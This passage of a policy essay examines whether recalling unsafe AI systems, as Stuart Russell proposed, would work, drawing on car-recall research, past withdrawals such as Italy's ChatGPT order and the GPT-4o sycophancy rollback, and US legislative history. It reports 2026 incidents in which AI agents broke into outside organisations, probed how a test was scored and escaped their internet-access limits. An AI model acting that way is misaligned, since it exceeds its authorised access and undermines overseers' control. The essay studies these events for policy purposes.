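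Newer vehicles were much more likely to be repaired. Between 2018 and 2022, 84 per cent of vehicles got the repair when the oldest one in the recall was no more than three years old, compared with 34 per cent when the oldest was at least ten. New cars go back to dealers for servicing, and dealers know how to reach the first buyer. Delays also discouraged owners. The rate was about 67 per cent when the repair was ready within 60 days, and about 45 per cent when it took a year.

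The seriousness of the danger seems to have mattered less. NHTSA checked whether words such as "death", "fire" and "crash" in recall descriptions helped predict how many owners would respond. None was among the three best predictors, which were the vehicles' age, the manufacturer and the delay. The agency warns that such words are a poor measure of danger, but the repair rate was also low in Mercedes-Benz's recalls of Takata airbags, which could explode and throw metal fragments at the driver. Only 12 per cent of the vehicles in those recalls had been repaired by the fifth report, compared with 70 per cent in the company's other recalls. However, many of the cars with Takata airbags were old, and replacement parts were scarce.

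When a chatbot runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can replace or switch off the model for every user at once, which protects even users who never hear about the recall. Some car recalls now work in a similar way. In 2024 GAO, the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that a growing number of car recalls needed only new software, which manufacturers could send remotely.

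Blumenthal's objection is therefore weak for hosted models. But switching off a model cuts off all its users at once, including any hospital that relies on it.

### Whether carmakers learn from recalls

Russell was more interested in what the maker of a faulty product would do next than in the product itself. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (2013), Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert tested something close to this with data on 27 makes of car between 1995 and 2011. They measured the size of each make's recalls relative to its sales in the previous year, then looked at what happened over the next two years.

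Larger recalls led to fewer defects in the following year's new cars, and then to fewer injuries and fewer recalls. The defect figures covered all of a make's new models, including those that had not been recalled, so Kalaignanam and colleagues interpreted the improvement as learning. If companies had only repaired the faulty cars, their other models would not have become more reliable.

The effect was small, however. An average make had about 70 injuries from vehicle faults per million cars sold. The main estimate implies that a make would have about 0.9 fewer injuries per million two years after increasing its recalls by as many cars as it had sold in the previous year. That increase would more than double the average recall, but injuries would fall by little more than 1 per cent. Some of this fall might have happened anyway, since a company that has had an unusually bad year often does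 better afterwards.

Car makes that shared more parts and factories across their models improved more after a recall. AI developers often build many products on one underlying model, so a lesson from one fault could spread quickly. But highly regarded makes showed no significant improvement, perhaps because customers treated their recalls as flukes. The most popular chatbots come from well-known companies, whose reputations might protect them in the same way.

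Every make in the study faced the threat of a recall throughout the period, so the data can't show what the threat does on its own. Kalaignanam and colleagues measured how companies behaved after a large recall, whereas Russell hoped companies would do the research beforehand to avoid one. The study's explanation for the improvement is that companies without failures become overconfident and ignore warnings until a large recall forces them to pay attention. If that is right, an AI company might have to lose a product before it took the threat seriously.

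Companies may also learn less from recalls they are forced to make. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, found that carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls than from those the government forced on them. They measured learning by how many forced recalls a company had later. A company that is forced to act may do the minimum, and is less likely to look for the cause than one that chose to act. The recalls Russell proposed would all have been involuntary, although a company might withdraw a product early to avoid an order.

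Kalaignanam and colleagues also cite research on medical devices by Thirumalai and Sinha (2011), which suggested that manufacturers with more experience of recalls had fewer recalls later. Medical device recalls are also milder than Russell's rule. The Food and Drug Administration can order a recall, but companies start nearly all of them, and the device may need only a new label or a repair at the hospital.

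NHTSA must investigate before it can seek to compel a carmaker to recall vehicles. It aims to finish a preliminary evaluation in 120 days and an engineering analysis in a year, but a government review of some of its 2018 and 2019 investigations found averages of 617 and 1,001 days, according to Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023). If an agency had opened an investigation into GPT-4 when OpenAI released it in March 2023 and taken that long over each stage, it would finish in August 2027, long after OpenAI had replaced the model. Russell wanted withdrawal to be immediate, which would require a much faster procedure than the one for cars.

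### Copies that nobody can recall

A removal rule has little power over an open-weight model. A carmaker can at least write to its registered owners, but nobody keeps a list of everyone who has a copy of the model, and anyone who has one can make more and pass them on.

At the July hearing, Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had written to Meta about its language model LLaMA, whose first version had leaked. He also described how a group had altered Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, specifically to make sexual images of people without their consent. That group was not the original developer, so removing the developer's own product would not have removed the altered version.

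A recall could still require websites to stop offering a model and businesses to stop using it. Most banks and hospitals would obey, so a recall could protect people from an open model that made biased decisions or false accusations. It would do much less to prevent a biological attack, because someone planning one would keep their copy of the model.

Russell's incentive is also weaker for companies that give their models away. Such a company loses no sales of a model when the government bans it, though it may lose customers for services built around it. To make the company do safety research, the government would have to threaten something else, such as refusing permission to release its next model.

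### AI systems withdrawn or restricted before 2026

Companies and governments have already taken several AI systems out of use, and these cases show what a company does to get its product back into use.

In an early example of restricting an AI system, Microsoft limited conversations with its Sydney chatbot after it told a journalist in February 2023 to leave his wife. Each conversation could have only five prompts, and Microsoft then wiped the chatbot's memory of it. Russell called this a "panicked response" in his written testimony. The limit prevented long, strange conversations but did not require Microsoft to find out why the chatbot had behaved that way.

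Italy tried something much closer to Russell's rule a few months before he testified. On 31 March 2023 the Garante, the country's data protection authority, announced an order against ChatGPT. It objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced inaccurate information about people. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day.

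The Garante then said that before the service could return, OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to that use, provide ways to correct or delete false information, and ask new users their age. ChatGPT was available again on 28 April, four weeks after the order.

OpenAI told the Garante that it was technically impossible, for the time being, to correct the model's mistakes about people. It offered to delete inaccurate information instead, and the Garante let the service return. This counts against Russell's argument. The order quickly produced better privacy notices and new controls. But for false statements about people, the fault closest to those on his list, the regulator accepted deletion in place of correction, and OpenAI came no closer to a model that could tell truth from falsehood.

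Still, the Garante's order may have helped change one of OpenAI's practices. Russell told Senator Blackburn in July that OpenAI had at first collected data from users' conversations and had later said it would stop, which he called a change of heart. The Garante had demanded a way for people to object to the use of their data only a few months earlier.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italian programmers with others in Europe after Italy banned ChatGPT. The Italians' output on GitHub, a website for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose significantly. People can therefore get round a national recall of a hosted chatbot if the company keeps offering it in other countries, though this is less of a problem if the company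 shuts the model down everywhere.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, without being ordered to. The update had made the model flatter users and support their bad ideas. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. None of the company's pre-release tests had measured flattery. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but that it released the update anyway because its automated tests and its trial with users looked good.

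OpenAI promised to add such tests and to treat similar problems as reasons to stop a launch. Russell would have approved, but the company made this promise because of embarrassment and complaints. It also lost very little, since customers kept paying for ChatGPT while it ran the older model. Under a removal rule, many developers could do the same if the government let them return to the previous version. A recall would then rarely threaten their survival, and Russell was relying on that threat.

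The closest match to his list came at the end of October 2025. Blackburn, a senator who had questioned him, complained to Google that its open-weight model Gemma had generated a false accusation of sexual misconduct against her. She called this defamation and told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. Google said that Gemma was meant for developers and that ordinary users had been asking it factual questions.

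Google kept Gemma available to developers through its programming interface, and anyone could still download the parameters. The company had responded to the complaint by making it harder for ordinary people to ask Gemma questions, which did not make the model more truthful.

| System | Who acted | How fast | What had to happen before it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The data protection authority | Blocked about a day after the order; back in four weeks | Privacy notices, an age check, and ways to object to data use and delete false information |
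| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI | Rollback began three days after release | Nothing that any outsider required; the older version replaced it |
| Gemma in AI Studio, 2025 | Google, after a senator's complaint | Within days of the complaint | Nothing that any outsider required; developers kept their access |

Removal was quick in all three cases, so supporters of Russell's rule can fairly say that it is practical for hosted models. There is much less evidence that the threat of removal leads to the research he expected. Each company found an easier way to resolve the problem, and no one required it to prove that the fault would never recur. A strict law could demand that proof, but no developer could supply it for a large language model. An agency would then have to choose between keeping a popular product off the market indefinitely and accepting something weaker, as the Garante did after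 four weeks.

Customers would also push an agency to leave AI systems on the market. In his written testimony, Russell worried that people who relied on chatbots for emotional support were vulnerable to changes in the software. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the old one for paying customers within days. If a regulator removed a popular chatbot, the same people would complain to the regulator and to their senators.

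### The break-ins of 2026

None of those systems had broken into a computer, one of the behaviours on Russell's list. In 2026 several did.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, which investigated, reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in a test of hacking skills took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

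On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. The incidents went back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. The company reported a fourth incident in September.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

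OpenAI's problems continued after its pause. On 20 September, ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this wider pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

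Officials also responded, mostly by seeking information. Hawley opened a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and the Federal Trade Commission confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

A recall of marketed products might not have applied to most of these incidents, just as it might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to classify, since Anthropic sells its Opus models. Russell did not say whether unacceptable behaviour had to occur while a customer was using the system. On a broad reading, a break-in during a test would be enough to remove a commercial model. That would cover more dangers, but it would also punish companies for running tests that reveal them.

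Supporters of a removal rule can point out that the companies stopped important work for weeks and survived, which counters the claim that a compulsory halt would be impractical or ruinous. But the pauses mostly affected training and testing, which don't directly bring in money from customers. A company that can postpone a training run may still be unable to afford losing its main product indefinitely.

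Opponents can take the same pauses as a sign that no law is necessary, since the companies acted without one. The companies had strong reasons to act, because an AI company needs customers to trust it with their computers, and a break-in at another firm can lead to lawsuits. But they also faced the threat of new laws, with an investigation under way and senators demanding votes, so the pauses don't show what they would have done without pressure from Washington.

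A more basic weakness of the voluntary pauses was that each company decided for itself when to start again. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It had also ended its August pause on its own judgement, and another agent escaped its limits in September. Blumenthal had warned in July 2023 that companies under economic pressure "can cut corners". An outside body might have made the same mistake in August, but it would not have lost money by waiting.

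The 2026 cases therefore support a legal power to stop dangerous work more strongly than they support Russell's version of it. Such a power would have to cover training and testing, as it would under some of the 2026 bills. The cases provide little evidence on whether the fear of losing a product makes companies do more research, because no company lost one over a break-in.

### Why a company might hide a violation

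The threat of a recall also gives companies a reason to hide violations, as the car industry has shown. In 2017 Takata, whose airbags led to the recalls described above, pleaded guilty to fraud for giving its customers false test results. Kalaignanam and colleagues quote a 1983 newspaper report that General Motors was trying to avoid a recall by persuading the government that it "isn't dangerous" if a car's rear wheel and axle fall off.

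Delay is more common than fraud and harder to punish. Roddel's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* describes research in which Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame found that carmakers time their recalls to limit the fall in their share price. After one company issues a recall, several competitors quickly follow, which suggests that some had been waiting for another firm to take most of the bad publicity. The companies may not do this consciously, but people keep driving the defective cars in the meantime.

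The reports that Russell wanted before any recall would therefore have to be compulsory. The penalty for hiding a violation must also exceed the cost of admitting it, and the gap must be wider when the company is less likely to be caught. Suppose a recall would cost a company $500 million, and outsiders have a one-in-five chance of discovering an unreported violation. If the company stays silent, it pays for the recall only one time in five, an average of $100 million. The fine for concealment, added to the cost of the recall, would have to exceed $2 billion to make reporting cheaper. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day for refusing to take part in testing. At that rate, a fine would take about five and a half years to reach $2 billion.

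Better detection helps a great deal. If outsiders had an even chance of discovering the violation, a fine of just over $500 million would be enough. This is a good argument for protecting employees who report violations and for giving independent testers access to models. A law could also be more lenient with companies that report promptly, for example by letting them keep selling a model while they repair it. But each such concession weakens the fear of removal, which was supposed to motivate companies to fund the research.

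A legal duty to report defects makes concealment riskier but does not end it. Carmakers already have this duty, and the delays that Wowak studied still occurred.

It also does nothing about violations that a company has not noticed. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and Anthropic's incidents had begun more than three months before it made them public. The law would therefore have to require developers to monitor their systems and keep records. It would also have to give victims such as Hugging Face a place to report attacks whose source they don't know.

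### How a removal rule could be tested

Better evidence would have to separate real improvements from quick fixes. Congress could require independent testers to examine a model when it leaves the market and again before it returns, using questions the company has not seen. They should also test the company's other models, much as Kalaignanam and colleagues looked at cars outside the recall. If only the recalled chatbot improved, the company had probably just added a filter. If all its chatbots became more truthful, the company would have learned something about its models, as Russell predicted.

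The effect of the threat itself is harder to measure, because a national law would apply to every large developer at once. Congress could introduce the rule in stages, for example by first covering systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, then adding defamation two years later. If the first two behaviours became rarer in tests while defamation stayed as common as before, the threat would be a likely cause, provided the tests had not changed and no other new rule or technique explained the difference.

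Records of who discovered each violation would help an agency detect concealment. If the agency learned of most violations from victims and journalists, it would have reason to think that companies were hiding them or failing to look for them. It would be more encouraging if companies reported most violations themselves, but the agency would still need surprise inspections to find unreported ones.

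Counting break-ins would not be enough to show whether a removal rule worked, because there are too few of them. Suppose developers disclosed five in the year before the rule and two in the year after. Even if the true rate were still five a year, two or fewer would occur by chance in about one year out of eight. A drop in disclosures could also mean that companies had become better at concealing break-ins.

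## Why Congress has passed no licensing law

Neither chamber of Congress has voted on whether to license AI developers. Blumenthal and Hawley never turned the licensing part of their 2023 framework into a bill, and the four senators who proposed licences in April 2024 dropped the idea before introducing their bill. Evidence of who opposed licensing therefore has to come from votes on related bills and statements by the people involved.

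### The Senate's first attempt

The first part of the framework to fail was also the simplest, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. On 13 December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips committee and debate but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected, and the bill expired with that Congress. One objection doesn't show that most senators opposed the bill, but it meant the two sponsors could not get it any further unless the Senate's leaders gave it floor time.

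The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, ran a separate process, holding nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. At these private meetings, senators heard from executives, researchers and advocates. Bengio spoke at one. Hawley stayed away from the first and complained that the Senate was inviting the biggest technology companies to advise it in private.

In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues from both parties published a roadmap that left existing committees to write the laws and did not propose licences. Its best-known recommendation was an annual target of at least $32 billion in AI spending outside defence, though news reports often give this figure as a total over three years. According to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026), there was little follow-up.

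Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg blame Congress's inaction on closed-door hearings. They work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose guidelines gave Russell the idea for his termination obligation, and they had asked Schumer in June 2023 to hold public hearings instead. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that without public hearings, neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or why Congress needed to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

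The forums and the roadmap used up eight months of a two-year Congress and finished less than six months before a presidential election. But the forums' secrecy does not explain well why licensing in particular failed, because Blumenthal's subcommittee had discussed licensing at three public hearings in 2023 and published the transcripts.

### A new president and a vote on state laws

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order had required developers to report their largest models, but not to obtain a licence.

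Republicans in Congress then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

That margin makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz had championed the moratorium and voted to remove it only after a compromise collapsed. Senators who wanted strict federal rules could vote the same way as those who wanted none but disliked Washington overriding the states. The vote shows that almost no senator would defend a ban on state laws with nothing to replace them, but it reveals very little about what replacement senators would have supported.

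Congress did pass one AI law that year. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored it, and the House approved it by 409 votes to 2. Blumenthal and Hawley had called for a ban on such deepfakes in their framework. The law does not take the AI systems that make these images off the market.

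Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, their testing bill, on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the same day. Cruz had become the committee's chairman by then, and the committee has not acted on the bill.

After Republicans failed to override state AI laws through Congress, they turned to the executive branch. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a team of lawyers solely to fight these laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome would also lose access to some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules could displace state laws like Colorado's.

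Colorado had already given way in May 2026, when its governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Whether or not he is right, an executive order that threatens states with lawsuits and the loss of funding can make a state reconsider its law.

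### The calls for regulation in 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an order suggesting that AI companies voluntarily share new models with the government for a 30-day review before release. Barely a day later, the companies asked Congress for broader legislation, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Altman told Semafor that policymakers could reconcile the order with OpenAI's recommendations, which included mandatory review of models.

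When asked whether Congress could pass something that year, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, replied, "It's June." The midterm elections were five months away. Semafor found that Republicans such as Hawley were reluctant to give AI companies anything that looked like a win, while many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over what passed.

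The break-ins that summer increased the pressure. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, and three days later Amodei, Altman and Musk backed a slower pace. On 14 September Trump wrote on social media that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not smother American innovation, and Solender reported that Johnson did not plan to act before the House left for a six-week recess. John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, was more open to legislation. He told AP that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming America's ability to stay ahead.

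Thune's negotiations with Cruz and Klobuchar stalled before the month ended. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that no committee would act before the election. Cruz said that the two parties had not agreed on a bill and that he was frustrated.

Later that day Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked for unanimous consent, as Hawley had in 2023, to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable standards, and developers of the most advanced models would have to give it access at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected again. He thought the bill gave the board and the department too much power, and he wanted a role for independent judges, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also insisted that federal standards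 deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

### The White House accord

While Cruz was blocking Warner's bill, Trump was having lunch with technology executives at the White House. He and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, whose title omits the word "artificial", which Trump had decided the government should stop using.

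Each company promised four layers of checks. It would monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and have an internal team confirm that the monitoring worked. An outside auditor or evaluator would then assess the whole arrangement, and an independent committee of the company's board would make sure the company fixed any problems. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document, which Trump called "morally binding", imposes no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance, and does not specify what the auditors must test.

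The accord is more specific than the commitments that companies made to Biden in 2023, because it names the people inside and outside a company who are supposed to check its work. The administration later added dates. Companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But if an auditor finds a model dangerous, the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop the model's release. The text does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

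Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked on the Senate floor whether companies approaching some of the largest share sales in history would put safety before the value of those sales.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The force is also to consider how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC and is investigating several of those companies. Ferguson has also warned companies against using safety fears to win rules that would protect them from competitors, an advantage he called a "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

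### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with majorities that Lau and colleagues put at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December. His spokeswoman promised comprehensive AI legislation from January.

A larger majority does not settle what the law should contain. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an AP report from early December, found no clear consensus on the core ideas. The leading proposals, which did not include licensing, were federal safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reports and transparency rules.

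Trump can also veto whatever Congress passes. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need the votes of four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a veto would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House.

### Explanations for the inaction

Trump's opposition is the best single explanation for why Congress passed no licensing law in 2025 and 2026. Johnson largely deferred to the White House, and Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, a leader of the House's AI caucus, told AP that there was enough support to pass several AI bills. "It's very much a leadership issue," he said. Nobody can check Beyer's count without a vote, and he is a Democrat criticising Republican leaders. Still, Hawley and some other Republicans did support mandatory rules.

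For the first sixteen months after the framework appeared, Biden was president and was asking for legislation, and Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule, so the presidency can't explain the failure to pass a law in that period. Republicans controlled the House, and a licensing law would have needed their support, but the Senate did not send them a bill. Schumer's slow process and the difficulty of turning a 500-word framework into a law that said which models needed a licence are better explanations.

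Competition between committees made legislation harder to pass. Blumenthal and Hawley had developed their ideas in a Judiciary subcommittee, but S. 2938 went to Commerce, where Cruz had different priorities. Committees competed again after the 2026 elections, when Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee to bring the work on AI together. Cruz told reporters that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense". Lau and colleagues noted that some incoming House committee leaders also lobbied against a special panel to protect their own jurisdictions. This competition helps explain why Congress finds a comprehensive law so difficult, but it explains less about S. 2938, which needed only one committee to act.

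The evidence that lobbying prevented a licensing law is mixed. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Larger companies such as Google and Meta spent far more, but they also lobbied on many other subjects. In August 2025, technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. These sums show that the industry cared about the outcome, but not which bills it stopped. OpenAI was also asking for licensing in 2023, when a licensing law had its best chance of passing.

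The industry also lost some important fights. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wanted a single national standard in place of state laws but did not get one from Congress. Its chief economist estimated that the standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast AI would spread. CCIA also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in 2026, but he signed it.

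The industry probably had more influence in tying safety rules to the dispute over state AI laws. Cruz wants a federal law that overrides them. Many Democrats will accept one only if stronger state laws survive, as they would under the revised FRONTIER Act. A senator who supports safety testing may therefore vote against a bill requiring it because of an unrelated clause about state laws. The April 2024 licensing plan had the support of two Republicans, at a time when nobody was demanding a bargain over state laws.

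Opponents of regulation often cite China. Johnson said in September 2026 that if Congress over-regulated AI, "we'll lose the race to China". Trump said there would be no second place, according to AP's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The argument clearly matters to both men, but it's hard to tell how much difference it made. Johnson also said that legislatures reflexively cover things in red tape, so he might have opposed the bills even if China had no AI companies. Hawley is as worried about China as anyone in the Senate, yet he supports mandatory testing, partly for national security reasons.

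Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, told AP that Congress had not settled election security or balanced the budget, and asked why anyone would expect it to deal with AI. A bipartisan bill on children's safety online had also stalled repeatedly, though it did not involve licences. Warner thought that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

### What the two sponsors did next

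Hawley and Blumenthal moved on to other parts of their framework. In October 2025 they introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Keith (2026) reports in *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* that a year later they sent Google nine questions about AI in schools, including questions about the company's research into possible harm to children.

Hawley also returned to lawsuits. According to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which covers hacking and provides for both civil and criminal liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that his call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

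The dates suggest that the sponsors' loss of interest was at most a small part of why licensing failed. Hawley had preferred lawsuits since May 2023, before he put his name to any licensing proposal, and both sponsors were still asking for a vote on S. 2938 in September 2026. By then, however, neither was asking Congress to pass a licensing requirement, and a proposal without a sponsor is unlikely to get a vote, whatever the president thinks of it.

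### Public opinion

Many Americans were worried about AI well before Congress began to consider licences. The Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In November 2021, 37 per cent of the 10,260 adults it surveyed were more concerned than excited.

Hickok and Rotenberg compare this with Pew's figure of 52 per cent for June 2026 as evidence that concern has grown. But Pew had already measured 52 per cent in August 2023, in a survey of 11,201 adults. Nearly all of the rise came before the framework, and by this measure the public was no more worried after three years of inaction. Among adults aged 18 to 34, however, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 40 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026.

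People can be concerned about AI without wanting a law. A Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025 came closer to the question before Congress. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and developing AI quickly, even if this meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Gallup did not specify any particular rule, and some respondents may have been thinking of data security rather than AI safety. Still, the question included the main argument against regulation, that it slows development, and few respondents accepted it.

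In September 2026 the AP-NORC poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". News of the break-ins that month may have raised the figure.

An NBC exit poll in November found that 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined two subjects, the result isn't clear evidence of a mandate for AI safety. Someone angry about a data centre raising the local electricity bill would have given the same answer as someone afraid of losing control of AI. In the same poll, 76 per cent opposed a new data centre in their community, and voters supported restrictions on data centres in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. Data centres therefore probably account for much of the 56 per cent.

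None of these polls asked about licences, so they can't show that the public wanted a licensing law, but they make it hard to argue that Congress held back because voters opposed regulation. Until 2026, Congress seems to have faced little pressure to act, since a senator could ignore a worry that most people shared as long as few of them based their vote on it.

### What the states enacted

States have passed their own AI laws without waiting for Congress. By CCIA's count, legislators introduced 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. The laws most relevant to the July 2023 testimony apply to developers of the most powerful models.

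California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in S. 2938. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report before releasing a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

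California's SB 53 does not license developers or let any official block a release or remove a system. If a company released a system after tests showed that one answer in 200 helped with making a pathogen, the state could fine the company for breaking its own published plan, but would have little to object to if the plan allowed the release.

New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though it did not require them to get approval before a release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended version drops the prohibition and largely follows California's SB 53. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and makes large developers register with a new state office. It takes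 effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it does not require a licence or let the government block a release or recall a model.

As introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, California's SB 813 would let private organisations approved by the state certify AI models as safe. A developer would not need a certificate to release a model, but having one would give it a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A lenient certifier could therefore help a company defend itself against such lawsuits from people it had harmed. If a model proved unsafe, the organisation could withdraw the certificate. The developer would lose its legal protection but could go on selling the model.

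Semafor described Illinois's law, SB 315, as relatively strong and reported that Anthropic supported it. OpenAI wanted Congress to build on it. The law is probably more like the other state laws than like a licence. The FRONTIER Act draws on standards from California, Illinois and New York. The original bill would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, but it did not list permission to release a model or removal from the market.

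Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, wants his state to require published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers too. He withdrew his bill in 2026 and intends to bring it back. In a debate on 1 December, more than three years after Russell, Bengio and Amodei testified, he said that states should remain free to deal with deepfakes, fraud and children's safety, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He objected to a proposal in Congress to suspend states' powers for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.
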